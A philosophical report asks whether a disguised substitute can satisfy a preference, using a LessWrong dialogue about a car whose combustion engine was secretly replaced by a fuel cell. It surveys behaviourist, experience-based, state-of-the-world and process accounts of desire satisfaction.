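# Does satisfying a preference depend on the underlying process, or only on behaviour and experience?

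## The car with the wrong engine: what the question asks

In this report, "preference" and "desire" both mean wanting one thing, or wanting it more than another. Much of economics measures how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer, and one family of ethical theories holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Anyone who uses either approach needs to know when a person has got what they wanted. This is usually easy to tell. A man who wants a cup of coffee has it once the coffee is in front of him, and he is unlikely to care how the machine heated the water.

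The question is harder when someone wants one thing and receives a substitute that behaves the same and feels the same but works differently inside. Perhaps they have what they wanted, and their interest in how it works inside was confused. Or perhaps they don't, in which case a preference can go unsatisfied although nothing in anyone's behaviour or experience reveals this.

*Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)*, a dialogue on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem well. Galaxy ("Gal") test-drives a used 2018 Chevrolet SS with its seller, Fuller Chen. The car is fast but eerily quiet, so she pulls into an empty parking lot and asks why. Fuller explains that he has replaced the engine with a fuel cell and is asking no more than the price of an ordinary SS. Gal admires the performance but turns the car down because she wants an internal combustion engine. The dialogue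 opened a series that was ultimately about subjective experience. The pseudonymous torekp (2015) continued the series on 3 May with *The language of desire (post 2 of 3)*, so the dialogue dates from that day or shortly before.

The two machines work differently. General Motors' *Give it some gas* (2025) explains that a fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to produce power, water and heat. The power is electricity, which turns a motor. A combustion engine burns fuel inside its cylinders, and the expanding gas pushes the pistons.

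### Fuller's arguments

Fuller first appeals to what Gal would experience as the driver. The car already has a speaker that makes noise for the safety of pedestrians, and he could have it play the roar of a conventional engine. A vibrating cam or two would reproduce the shaking. He offers to do the work for free and let Gal take the car on a tour. If she can't tell the difference, he says, she should buy it. Gal doesn't dispute that the car would pass this test, but she rejects the test because she cares about "the underlying reality, the underlying cause", which a tour wouldn't reveal. Her answer seems fair. A test can show that she has got what she wants only if it tests for that, and Fuller's test doesn't check the underlying cause.

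Fuller could have pressed Gal harder. When she first explains herself, she lists the roar, the vibrations, and knowing that something is literally exploding to push her along. The speaker and the cams can supply the roar and the vibrations, but Fuller can't supply the knowledge, because nobody can know something that isn't true. At most, he could have made her believe it by lying to her.

He wonders next whether she has something against hydrogen. She doesn't, because she cares about the process rather than the material. Real cars can use the same fuel in different processes, so this distinction isn't a dodge, though her nickname makes it sound like one. Green Car Journal lists the Mazda RX8-RE and the BMW Hydrogen 7 among vehicles that burned hydrogen in internal combustion engines. If Gal means what she says, that Mazda would suit her and Fuller's Chevrolet would not, though both run on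 hydrogen.

Fuller then argues that since Gal came to love combustion engines by working on them in her father's repair shop, she might come to love fuel cells in the same way. Gal agrees that she might, but she isn't asking for "motivational reform". Replacing a preference with one that is easier to satisfy does not satisfy the original. If a waiter who has run out of fish persuades a diner to have soup, the diner may enjoy the soup, but the waiter has not satisfied the diner's preference for fish.

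One reader of the story made the point better. If a little time with fuel cells would change what Gal chooses, the change might count as reforming her motives, or as removing ignorance so that she could pursue what she really wanted. Which description fits depends on whether she has a mistaken belief about fuel cells that the experience would correct. There is little sign of one in the story, since she has driven the car and was impressed by it.

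Fuller's last argument is that her desire may be irrational. He asks whether driving a combustion car is really a terminal value for her. A terminal preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something because of what it leads to. "Heck if I know!" she answers. But she doesn't need an answer to see that this car won't do. The next day she buys one with a combustion engine, paying a little more for very slightly less acceleration.

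Most readers who commented took Gal's side, several because they thought preferences can't be irrational. That overlooks some ways a preference can be faulty. Another commenter replied that desires are part of the world, that people have some influence over which ones they end up with, and that keeping a bad one may be a mistake. A preference can also rest on a false belief, or require giving up more of other goods than the person would accept on reflection. Neither seems true of Gal, who knows what she is giving up, which isn't much. One commenter proposed making death her only alternative to the fuel cell. She would presumably then take the fuel cell, but this would show only that she wants some things more than combustion. People want plenty of things for their own sake that they wouldn't die for. The author, torekp, thinks Gal's desire isn't irrational because a desire can become permanently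 fixed on something through early experience.

Gal does not know her own terminal values, so it is unclear why she wants a combustion engine. She might want it for the roar, in which case the speaker would be enough. One reader suggested that she might be an engine specialist who wants a car she can repair herself, in which case the fuel cell fails for a practical reason. Another reader suspected that she wants to belong to a culture built around gasoline engines, in which case the car has to be one that other enthusiasts would accept. The hard question arises in its pure form only if she wants combustion for its own sake. Her refusal fits several of these readings, and her talk of underlying causes supports the last but does not prove it.

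### Getting what one wants and feeling content

The content of a preference is the condition that must be true for the preference to be fulfilled. For Gal, it is roughly that she has a car powered by an internal combustion engine. If she has such a car, her preference is fulfilled, whether or not she knows it. Felt satisfaction is the contentment, or the end of restlessness, that often follows fulfilment but can also occur without it.

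Feeling satisfied and having a preference fulfilled can occur separately. If Fuller fitted the speaker and the cams before Gal arrived and kept quiet about the fuel cell, she would drive home delighted, but her preference would be unfulfilled. If she instead bought the genuine car and a prankster convinced her that it was another of Fuller's conversions, she would be miserable despite having exactly the car she wanted. The everyday word "satisfied" covers both the feeling and the fulfilment, which is part of why Fuller's offer can sound so reasonable.

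A commenter made the same point with a higher-stakes case. Gal wants her husband to be faithful. Someone tells her that she should want only that he be faithful as far as she knows, because an affair that she never discovers and that doesn't otherwise affect her does her no harm. The commenter expected most people to side with Gal, and one reply did. Another reader said he didn't care if a partner broke a promise in ways that he would never learn of and that would never hurt him. The two readers disagree about whether unknown fulfilment matters, and neither reaction is enough to settle it. But both understood what it would mean for the husband to be unfaithful without Gal knowing, which is all the distinction requires.

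"Process" is ambiguous too. It can mean the mechanism at work now or the history that led to the present result. Gal's preference is about mechanism. Nothing she says suggests that she would mind the car's past if Fuller replaced the fuel cell with a combustion engine that afternoon. Fuller's attachment is at least partly to history. He calls the car a labour of love because he did the conversion himself, and an identical car from a factory presumably wouldn't mean the same to him. A clearer example from the comments compares two identical watches that differ only in their history, because one was a gift from your grandfather.

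The reader who brought up the watch called a preference for it "essentialist thinking", meaning roughly that it credits the object with a hidden essence. He thought the same of Gal's preference, insofar as nobody could perceive a difference between the two cars. In his view, only a mental tag sets the grandfather's watch apart. But the grandfather did hand over one watch and not the other, and that would remain true even if everybody forgot it. The charge fits the car even less well, because pistons are physical parts, and anyone can open the hood and check whether they are there.

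### Four grades of "indistinguishable"

An indistinguishable substitute is a replacement that passes a stated set of tests as well as the original does. Everything turns on the tests, and people tend not to state them. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. *Indistinguishable to the user in normal use.* The driver can't tell while driving.
2. *Indistinguishable to outside observers.* People who watch and listen from the pavement can't tell either.
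3. *Indistinguishable under every test short of opening the thing.* Instruments are allowed, but the hood stays shut.
4. *Indistinguishable under every possible test.* The hood comes up, and anyone may take the parts out and examine them.

The car that Gal actually drives doesn't reach even the first grade, because its silence distinguishes it from a gasoline car. Fuller's modifications are meant to secure the first two grades, since he promises that the car will seem the same from the cockpit and from outside. (This reading is charitable, because normal use includes stopping for fuel, and Gal would notice the hydrogen.) The third grade is much harder to reach. A chemist at the tailpipe would find water vapour and none of the carbon dioxide that burning gasoline gives off. Heat might also reveal the difference. A source quoted in Green Car Journal's piece on the Sequel, a General Motors fuel-cell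 vehicle, calls a fuel cell's energy conversion "totally different" from an engine's and notes that the coolant has to carry away much more heat. Still, a storyteller could give Fuller unlimited patience and let him disguise the exhaust, the coolant and the fuel filler too.

That version of the car is the useful one for philosophy, and it matches the one intended in *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)*. There, a car that drives and sounds right passes the "touring test", a pun on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, and "externally observable" means observable without looking under the hood. The post also makes clear that the original engine was doing something, even though Fuller can replace it, given a lot of other reworking, and the car will perform as before. If the engine were removed and not replaced, the car wouldn't move.

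A fuel-cell car cannot reach the fourth grade. A machine that passed every possible test for a combustion engine would have to burn fuel in cylinders, so it would be a combustion engine, and Gal could buy it with a clear conscience. The fourth grade therefore settles the dispute when someone cares about the present mechanism, but not when they care about history, because the two watches could match atom for atom and still only one would be the grandfather's.

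Much of the disagreement about Gal comes from sliding between these grades. Fuller's argument begins with a car whose difference she can't detect from the driver's seat and ends with a car that gives her no reason to refuse. Readers made the same shift. One argued from the premise that there were no perceivable differences, and another replied that there were, saying "Just look under the hood." The first then argued that, apart from the real engine's essence, no remaining difference would make her prefer it. This changed the claim from one about what anyone can detect to one about which detectable differences ought to count, which testing a car can't settle.

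Real examples are poor guides because they tend to fail at the low grades. One commenter compared Gal to people who prefer paper books to ebooks, or vinyl to MP3 files. Another pointed out that a paper book can be lent, resold, flicked through and read in a power cut. Someone who prefers paper for those reasons does not disagree with Fuller.

### Four accounts

Four rival accounts of what it takes to satisfy a preference apply to the disguised car. On the behaviourist account, observable behaviour determines both what a person wants and whether they have got it. Gal keeps looking for a car after seeing Fuller's and stops once she buys the other one, so Fuller's car wasn't what she wanted. On the experience account, only what a person experiences can satisfy their preferences in the sense that matters. Fuller's car fails on this account too, because Gal has seen the fuel cell, and no speaker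 will now give her the experience of driving what she believes is the real thing.

On the state-of-the-world account, a preference is satisfied exactly when its content is true. Gal's preference is to have a car with a combustion engine, and Fuller's car doesn't have one, so her preference isn't satisfied, whatever she feels. The process account adds that some preferences are for a way of producing a result, so the same result produced differently doesn't satisfy them. Gal wants acceleration from a combustion engine, and Fuller's car gets it from a fuel cell. Someone can hold both accounts by including the process in the content of the preference.

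On all four accounts, Gal should walk away from the car, so the story as written can't help us choose between them. The accounts differ if Fuller hides the fuel cell and Gal drives off happy, never finding out because nobody lifts the hood. Her search is over and her experience is just what she hoped for, so she has what she wanted on the behaviourist and experience accounts, but on the other two she has bought a car she didn't want.

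## The behaviourist account: what is wanted is what ends the search

The philosopher Bertrand Russell developed a largely behaviourist theory of desire in the third lecture of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). The theory is more plausible than its implication for Gal's disguised car makes it seem, because people are often poor judges of what they want, and animals want things but can't tell anyone.

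### Russell's behaviour-cycle

Russell thought that desire begins as a push away from present discomfort rather than a pull towards an imagined end. He considered the common-sense view, which treats a desire as an attitude towards something imagined, radically mistaken. On that view, hoping for rain and expecting rain involve the same thought of rain and differ only in the attitude.

A hungry dog's body lacks food, and the lack causes a disagreeable sensation. The sensation sets off a series of movements that tend to cause a certain result and that continue until the result comes about, unless interrupted. Russell calls such a series a "behaviour-cycle". It normally ends in quiescence, a state in which the animal rests or does only what keeps things as they are. The "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal "desires" that result while the cycle lasts. So if the dog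 roams about until it eats and then lies down, it desired to eat. Anyone can discover this by watching, and the dog can have the desire without having an idea of food.

Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that the theory isn't purely behaviourist, because discomfort is a feeling. But the feeling only starts the search, and what the desire is for depends on the result that ends it.

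Russell wanted to explain human desire in terms similar to those we use for animals. We say a dog wants its dinner because of how it behaves, so he thought it simplest to define the desire by the behaviour. Psychoanalysis influenced him even more, in Griffin's judgement. It persuaded him that people often act from motives they don't acknowledge even to themselves, so their actions are a better guide to their desires than their words. The First World War had already pushed him towards this view. He wrote in his autobiography that he had supposed most people liked money better than almost anything else, but discovered that they liked destruction even better.

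Russell also thought that people make mistakes about what will relieve their discomfort, and that only experience can correct them. A man who is restless at work might decide that he wants a promotion, get it, and be as restless as before. Russell would say that the man's mistaken belief gave him a real but "secondary" desire for the promotion, which led him to pursue it. Getting the promotion satisfied that desire, but not the primary desire for something else that had made him restless.

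The behaviourist's best point about Gal is that she could be wrong that she wants combustion at all. Perhaps she misses her father's repair shop, and no car will make her stop looking. Buying the car and seeing whether she settles down would be a reasonable way to find out. Most people would treat her settling down as fallible evidence that she got what she wanted. Russell makes the stronger claim that getting what she wanted consists in settling down, so on his theory nobody can get exactly what they wanted and be disappointed by it.

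### The punch and the pear

Russell's former student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected with an example. A man wants to eat an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so that he loses his appetite. The punch has ended his search, so if Russell is right, he wanted the punch all along.

Griffin, who quotes the objection from *Philosophical Remarks*, notes that Russell had used almost the same argument in 1913 against the American philosopher William James. James held roughly that an idea amounts to knowledge of a dog if it leads to the experience of a jumping, barking, hairy body. Russell imagined setting off for the next street to look for his dog and accidentally falling into a coal cellar, into which the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog without having known where it was. In Griffin's version, the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's 1921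 theory implies that he wanted to fall into a coal cellar.

Russell could reply that his definition excludes cycles that an accident interrupts. He defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements. But physical laws also operate on an animal that is walking about deliberately. Griffin imagines a bottle that slips from someone's fingers and smashes. If the person had let go on purpose, the hand and the bottle could have moved in the same way. We call the event an accident because we already know that the person wanted a drink, so Russell can't use accidents to work out what the person wanted.

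Wittgenstein's other example, from the *Blue Book*, doesn't involve an accident. Someone says that he wished for an apple but that a pear has satisfied him. People say such things, and everyone understands them. On Russell's theory the remark makes no sense, because if the pear ended the man's restlessness, he was wishing for a pear. He could also get the apple and stay restless. Wittgenstein concluded that the link between a wish and what fulfils it is logical and doesn't have to be learned from experience. Only an apple fulfils a wish for an apple, whatever else might calm the person down, much as only rain makes it true that it is raining.

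The pear is a stronger objection than the punch when the question is about substitutes. The punch hurts, so a behaviourist can hope to exclude it by requiring that the search end pleasantly. That requirement doesn't exclude the pear, which leaves the man perfectly content, as the disguised car would leave Gal.

### What a search tends to find

One repair is to ask how searches of a given kind usually end. People who go looking for apples seldom end up with a punch in the stomach. Griffin calls this the statistical version of Russell's theory and argues that it is circular. To find out how often apple-seeking ends with an apple, someone must first pick out the cases of apple-seeking. But the theory identifies apple-seeking by the result it tends to produce, so nobody can pick out the cases without already knowing the frequency.

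The repair would also give the wrong answer about people who are bad at what they attempt. A police force that rarely catches criminals would, on this version, want them to escape. Someone who keeps setting out to do 75 push-ups and giving up at 50 would have wanted to do 50 from the start. Inventors who tried to build a perpetual motion machine had no tendency to succeed, but it would be strange to conclude that they wanted something else.

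Griffin's simplest case is a person who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. Until the end, this person behaves just like someone who came for an apple. The natural way to tell the two apart is to ask what each would have done if there had been bananas in the bowl. Griffin doubts that Russell could have accepted this, because by then his whole philosophy tended against appeals to what would have happened.

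Edgar A. Singer Jr., an American philosopher of the time who held that mind is behaviour, was willing to make such appeals. He thought that an act's purpose could be discovered by experiment. Dennen (2022) explains in *Mind as an Experimental Object* that the experimenter varies the circumstances and looks for the effect that remains constant.

In a 1925 article, Singer imagines meeting a friend who is on his way to dine at his club. Singer suggests they dine together somewhere else, and the friend accepts. The club was therefore not essential, and the friend's purpose may have been to dine well. Singer then imagines the other place getting worse and worse. The friend keeps accepting, so a good dinner wasn't essential either, and Singer concludes that he only wanted to fill his stomach. If the friend would drop dinner altogether for an activity that has nothing in common with it, Singer calls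 him weak-willed.

Offering people a choice is a better test of what they want than waiting to see where a search stops. An experimenter can put bananas and apples in the same bowl and see which the person takes. The punch example doesn't count against this test either, since a man who wants an apple will decline a punch if someone offers him one.

But accepting an alternative proves less than Singer thought. The friend may have wanted dinner at the club more than anything else that evening and agreed to a worse one out of politeness. Besides, every dinner in the series is with Singer, so the friend could be accepting for the company. Singer could check this by sending the friend to eat alone, but the experiment can rule out only the possibilities that the experimenter thinks to test.

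If we vary the engine in Gal's case, the result depends on whether she knows about the change. If Fuller openly offers her cars with different engines, she turns down every one that lacks combustion. If he swaps the engines secretly and disguises them well, she accepts any car that roars, shakes and accelerates properly. By Singer's method, her purpose is combustion in the open experiment and a certain sort of drive in the secret one. The open experiment is surely the better guide, because Fuller deceives her in the secret one. Singer could treat her false belief as a further fact about how she is disposed to behave. But he would still have to explain why the experiment in which her beliefs are true should count for more, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle that.

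### Choice as preference

Economists have their own version of the behaviourist account, and it avoids the trouble over when a search ends. Paul Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on utility, an inner quantity that nobody can observe. He proposed instead that a consumer's choices be consistent with one another. Suppose that she buys a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p*, and a different bundle *y* at prices *q*. Write *p·x* for what *x* costs at prices *p*. Samuelson's condition is then:

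if *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y*.

If she bought *x* when she could have afforded *y*, then she buys *y* only when she cannot afford *x*. Economists call her purchase of *x* a revealed preference for *x* over *y*.

Gal's choices fit this account. She bought a car with a combustion engine when she could have bought Fuller's for a little less, so she has revealed a preference for her car over his. We can say this without knowing whether she is content, or whether her search is complete or was cut short.

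Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics is about choices, so evidence about brains or feelings can neither confirm nor refute its models. An economist who attributes a preference to someone is describing what that person would choose. That is sensible for forecasting how many fuel-cell cars will sell at a given price, but less helpful for judging whether a buyer got what she wanted.

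In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. He could have lived with her, but his choice hardly shows that he preferred death to that. For Hausman, a preference is a comparative evaluation of alternatives that takes into account everything the person cares about, and it produces a choice only in combination with the person's beliefs. If Gal buys the disguised car, she makes the same kind of mistake as Romeo and chooses a fuel cell without preferring it.

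Johanna Thoma answers this criticism in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists must refer to a person's beliefs to describe the options, but argues that this is a limited concession and that preference itself can still be defined in terms of choice. If we describe the options as they looked to Romeo, he chose death over life without Juliet, and his choice is no longer puzzling. Likewise, Gal chose what she took to be a car with a combustion engine.

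Thoma's reply seems right about what it is to have a preference, but it doesn't show, or claim to show, that we can tell from choices whether a preference is satisfied. If Gal's choice reveals a preference for combustion, then she hasn't got what she prefers in the disguised car. None of her choices reveal this, so someone would have to look under the hood to find out. An economist who wanted to infer from the purchase that Gal was better off would need to know that the car was what she thought it was.

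Franz Dietrich and Christian List raise a more general objection in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They argue that preferences are real states of mind and that behaviour is evidence for them, just as instrument readings are evidence for electrons but are not the electrons themselves. Imagine two people who own disguised cars and never open the hood. One wanted combustion and the other wanted only the roar, but they make the same choices for the rest of their lives. For Dietrich and List, their preferences can still differ. A behaviourist who counts only actual choices has to deny this, while one who also counts the choices they would make if they knew the truth can accept it. The second position is more defensible, though it means that most of the evidence for the difference consists of choices neither person will ever make.

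### Pleasure, reinforcement and sharper senses

Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, tries to reconcile Russell with Wittgenstein. He thinks Russell conflated different ways in which a desire can end, and he distinguishes mere cessation, satisfaction and fulfilment. If a man gives up hope of spaghetti carbonara this evening and stops wanting it, without finding anything to enjoy in its place, his desire has merely ceased. For Baumann, satisfaction also requires pleasure or relief, which the person's own behaviour must bring about in response to the discomfort.

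These distinctions exclude the punch, which makes the desire cease without satisfying it, and some happy accidents, such as a branch that falls on an itchy elbow and takes the itch away. They don't exclude the pear, because the man ate it in response to his craving and enjoyed it. Baumann doesn't claim otherwise. He accepts Wittgenstein's main point, that the content of a desire is the condition that would fulfil it, and thinks that this part of Russell's theory probably can't be repaired.

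Baumann hopes to preserve a link between desire and satisfaction in the mind of a rational person. It would be odd to say, "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" The remark makes sense if the speaker is hungry enough for several apples, or is settling for fruit because there is no steak. But if the apple won't be satisfying in any way, it is hard to see why the speaker still wants it. Baumann concludes that rational people who believe they want something also believe that getting it would be satisfying to some degree.

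Some ordinary desires seem to be exceptions. A person who wants to be cremated can rationally say that she will get no satisfaction from it, since she will be dead. Baumann could reply that "satisfying" here includes being worth choosing, a phrase he uses to explain the idea. But being worth choosing is very different from Russell's quiescence. Even where the link holds, it holds in only one direction. Gal expects a combustion car to satisfy her, but it doesn't follow that she wants whatever would satisfy her.

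Jamie Whyte's more ambitious account, in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), tries to derive what a desire is for from its effects. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the idea with an example in which someone's desire leads him to go to the fridge, where he gets some chocolate. The chocolate makes the desire go away and makes him more likely to go to the fridge the next time he has the same desire. According to Whyte, the desire is for chocolate because chocolate has both effects. A glass of sour milk or the punch might put a hungry person off food, but neither would encourage him to seek it out the next time he is hungry.

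This can't work for every desire. Nobody who gets the cremation that they wanted is around for it to reinforce anything. Whyte therefore proceeds in stages:

1. Extinction and reinforcement determine what a few "basic" desires are for.
2. Those desires determine what beliefs are about. A belief is true in whatever conditions would make the actions that it helps to cause succeed. If going to the fridge gets the person chocolate only when there is chocolate inside, then the belief behind the trip is that there is chocolate in the fridge.
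3. Those beliefs determine what the remaining desires are for. A desire is for whatever its actions would be guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them were true.

The third stage lets Whyte say that Gal wants a combustion engine even though she hasn't got one, but it doesn't separate the engine she wants from the fumes that come with it. She buys the disguised car because she believes that it has a combustion engine, and if that belief were true, buying the car would get her one. But if her beliefs were true, she would also get a car that roars and gives off exhaust fumes. Chandler notes that true beliefs may guarantee much more than the person cares about.

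Chandler's main objection is that the stages can't get started. The belief that there is chocolate in the fridge might combine with a desire to eat it or with a desire to hide it from the children. Whyte defines a true belief in terms of *any* desire that the belief might serve. To work out what the belief is about, we would therefore need to know what all these desires are for, including the ones the belief was supposed to help us interpret. If the belief served only the desire we started with, it couldn't help us interpret any others. Whyte could try to work out all the beliefs and desires together, but that isn't the procedure he describes.

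Whyte also saw that good substitutes are a problem for the first stage. Suppose a woman wants real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but can't distinguish them from imitation ones. The imitations would end her craving and bring her back to the same seller, just as real cherries would, so the rule wrongly counts the imitations as what she wanted. Whyte therefore requires that the result would still extinguish the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much her senses improved. If she could taste the difference, the imitations would no longer end her craving. Similarly, if Gal could see through the hood, she would keep looking for a car.

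This repair comes closest to distinguishing a combustion engine from a fuel cell that ends the search equally well. The two are physically different, so a driver with sharp enough senses would notice the difference, along with much else. If Gal could hear every tiny irregularity in an engine, she might become so fussy that no car on the market would do. That wouldn't show that the car she bought the day after meeting Fuller wasn't what she wanted. Whyte needs her senses to improve in ways that reveal what matters to her without changing what she wants. But he can't say which improvements those are without already knowing what she wants, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

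Sharper senses would not help with the grandfather's watch. If a thief replaces it with an atom-for-atom copy, the owner could examine the copy forever without finding a difference. He would go on wearing it happily, and on Whyte's rule he would have what he wanted. A behaviourist could instead ask whether the owner would stay content if he learned the truth, and whether Gal would if she learned about the fuel cell. Neither would, so this version gives the right answer in both cases. But it relies on facts about the watch and the engine that nobody can learn from the behaviour of two contented owners.

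## The experience account: only what is felt can satisfy

The owner of the copied watch and the buyer of the disguised car each have something other than what they wanted, and neither will ever know. A defender of the experience account would say it is hard to see how this makes their lives go worse, since their lives feel just as they would have felt with the real thing.

The principle behind this is that a fact that makes no difference to your experience can't make your life go better or worse for you. The principle covers only what is good or bad for you, so it allows that the thief who swapped the watch still did something wrong. It also allows that people can be harmed without knowing it. The philosopher James Griffin (not the Russell scholar of the same surname) observed in *Well-Being* (1986) that if you cheat him out of an inheritance he never expected, he may be worse off without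 knowing it. A defender of the experience account can agree, because the money would have paid for experiences that he now won't have. But a real combustion engine wouldn't give Gal any experience that the disguised car doesn't.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, quotes D. W. Haslett's complaint that opponents of the experience account tell fantastic stories but never explain why something that couldn't affect any of our experiences should leave us worse off. The obvious explanation is that the person wanted things to be otherwise. Whether that is good enough depends on exactly what the account's defender is claiming.

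### Wanting, benefit and experience

People often confuse three claims. The psychological claim is that people only ever want experiences. Hedonism about welfare is the claim that only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only unpleasant ones bad. What James Griffin called the experience requirement is the claim that getting what you want benefits you only if it enters your experience. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, similarly distinguishes hedonism as a theory of what causes people to act from hedonism as a theory of welfare.

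Hedonism doesn't depend on the psychological claim. People might want things besides pleasure and be wrong to think that those things are good for them, which is roughly what Silverstein believes. Hedonism does imply the experience requirement, and Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, considers the requirement the right motivation for hedonism. But someone can accept the requirement and reject hedonism. They might think that a scientist benefits from proving a theorem only if she knows that she has proved it, and that the benefit is the achievement rather than the pleasure she takes in it.

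Only the psychological claim would show that Gal never wanted an engine. The other two are about whether getting the engine would benefit her.

### Do people only ever choose feelings?

A common argument for the psychological claim starts from how people make decisions. Before she chooses, Gal imagines owning each car. Imagining the combustion car delights her, imagining the fuel-cell car doesn't, and this difference moves her to choose combustion. Her mind contains only ideas of the cars, so she compares how she reacts to those ideas. Proponents conclude that she is really choosing a feeling.

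The premises may well be true, but they describe what causes Gal's choice, while the conclusion is about what she is choosing. The same reasoning would give absurd results if applied to beliefs. Suppose a woman sees drops running down her window and comes to believe that it is raining. A visual experience caused her belief, but the belief is about the weather. If a neighbour was spraying the window with a hose, she was wrong, even though she did have the experience. Similarly, a feeling can cause Gal to choose an engine, and she can be wrong about whether she has got that engine.

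The argument also confuses the pleasure Gal feels now, as she imagines the car, with the pleasure she expects to feel when she drives it. She already has the present pleasure when she chooses, so she needn't buy a car to get it. And people sometimes choose outcomes in which they expect to feel nothing. A mother who buys life insurance feels relief when she imagines her children living comfortably after her death. But she doesn't seem to be buying the relief. If a salesman offered her, at half the price, a worthless policy and a pill that would make her forget it was worthless, she would surely refuse, even though she would get the same relief.

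Someone could reply that she refuses because the thought of accepting distresses her now. But it distresses her because she wants her children to have the money. If she only wanted the distress to end, she should be just as happy to take a second pill that removed it and then accept the salesman's offer.

Even when people do expect to enjoy what they choose, enjoyment may not be their only reason for choosing it. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a blogger who takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a post. The ibuprofen eases his pain, but he may also have taken it to get on with the post. Likewise, Gal will enjoy her combustion car but may also want it for other reasons. Some drivers probably want only the roar, but the psychological claim is that everyone wants only the experience, and the way people make decisions doesn't show that.

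### Wanting something and believing you have it

The experience account does not need the psychological claim. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, develops a precise version that allows people to want anything. He begins with the simple theory that a person is better off whenever something she wants is the case, and then refines it. The theory should count only what she wants for its own sake, and it should ignore desires she no longer has. For example, if a man has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week before it he comes to prefer easy listening, playing rock and roll does not make him better off.

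The last change is that what counts is the person's belief that she has what she wants. Heathwood calls the result Subjective Desire Satisfactionism. It works as follows:

1. If a person wants something for its own sake and believes at the time that it is the case, this is good for her by an amount equal to the strength of the desire.
2. If she wants it and believes that it is not the case, this is bad for her by the same amount.
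3. The value of her life for her is the sum of all these amounts.

Suppose Gal wants a combustion engine for its own sake, with a strength of 10. If Fuller fools her, the disguised car scores +10. If a prankster persuades her that a genuine car is a conversion, that car scores −10. Secretly swapping the two cars' engines would change neither score.

Heathwood thinks this is also the best version of hedonism, because on his analysis, being pleased that something is so is wanting it for its own sake while believing that it is so. He considers some apparent counterexamples. He once wanted Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got them. He explains that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. This explanation handles disappointment better than Russell's theory does. Another time, his wife unexpectedly massaged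 his shoulders, and he enjoyed it without having wanted it beforehand, but he began to want it as soon as he noticed it.

So on this theory Gal really is pleased with the disguised car. But Heathwood doesn't claim that her desire for a combustion engine is satisfied. He points out that on his theory something can be good for a person even if it satisfies none of her desires. His theory is therefore about how well off Gal is, and he can agree with her that she didn't get what she wanted.

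There is also a gap between Heathwood's argument and his theory. He brings in the person's state of mind so that events she never hears about, such as a stranger's recovery from illness, won't count as benefits to her. He proposes to count a satisfied desire only if she is aware that it is satisfied. But nobody can be aware of something that isn't the case, so Gal would gain nothing from the disguised car, which has no combustion engine. The theory he goes on to state requires only belief, which can be false. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the stricter condition that the desire must really be satisfied and the person must be aware of it. A philosopher can therefore accept the experience requirement and still side with Gal against Fuller. James Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, doubts that we need the requirement at all, since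 a list of the things that enhance a life would exclude remote events just as well.

Heathwood's formula may be more convincing as an account of happiness, since Gal is surely happy in the disguised car even if she isn't well off. Wayne Davis had proposed a similar account of happiness, and Heathwood later defended his own version in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*. Philosophers dispute this use of the formula too, and Feldman sets out to refute Davis in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*.

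Heathwood also defends counting false beliefs when it comes to welfare. He thinks a deceived life can be high in welfare, and that we judge it harshly because it is poor in other respects, such as dignity or achievement. For readers who aren't persuaded, he offers a modified theory on which satisfaction is worth more when the belief is true. Gal would then be better off with a real engine but, as Heathwood acknowledges, this gives up the idea that only her state of mind counts. In *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, Berkovski makes a similar complaint about Feldman's and Sumner's repairs to hedonism, arguing that they leave it indistinguishable from anti-hedonism.

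### The affair that nobody discovers

Deception by people we love is a harder case for the experience account than the engine is. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit describes a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If a theory counts only what he can detect by introspection, his believing that nobody is deceiving him is enough. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all his preferences about his own life, he is worse off if that belief is false.

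Nagel (1970), in *Death*, considers the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. On this view, it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, or if people who despise him are polite to his face, as long as he never suffers as a result. Someone who accepts this will say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they find out. Nagel thinks it is more natural to say that finding out makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad.

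Nagel is right that the man's unhappiness is about the betrayal. But this may show only that the man cared about his friends' loyalty, not that its absence had already made his life worse. A football fan who wakes to the news that her team lost overnight is unhappy about the loss because she wanted the team to win, yet few people would say that her life had been going worse while she slept. Betrayal seems different from a lost match, because the friendship is part of the man's own life. But Nagel's point about explanation doesn't establish that difference, so he has to rely on our judgement that the betrayed man is unfortunate.

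Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is meant to elicit that judgement more directly. Weijers (2017) retells the story in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* Two businessmen die believing they had loving wives, adoring children, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One of them was right. The other's wife was having an affair, his children and community were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business would soon be bankrupt. Their lives felt the same, but most people prefer the life of the man who was right.

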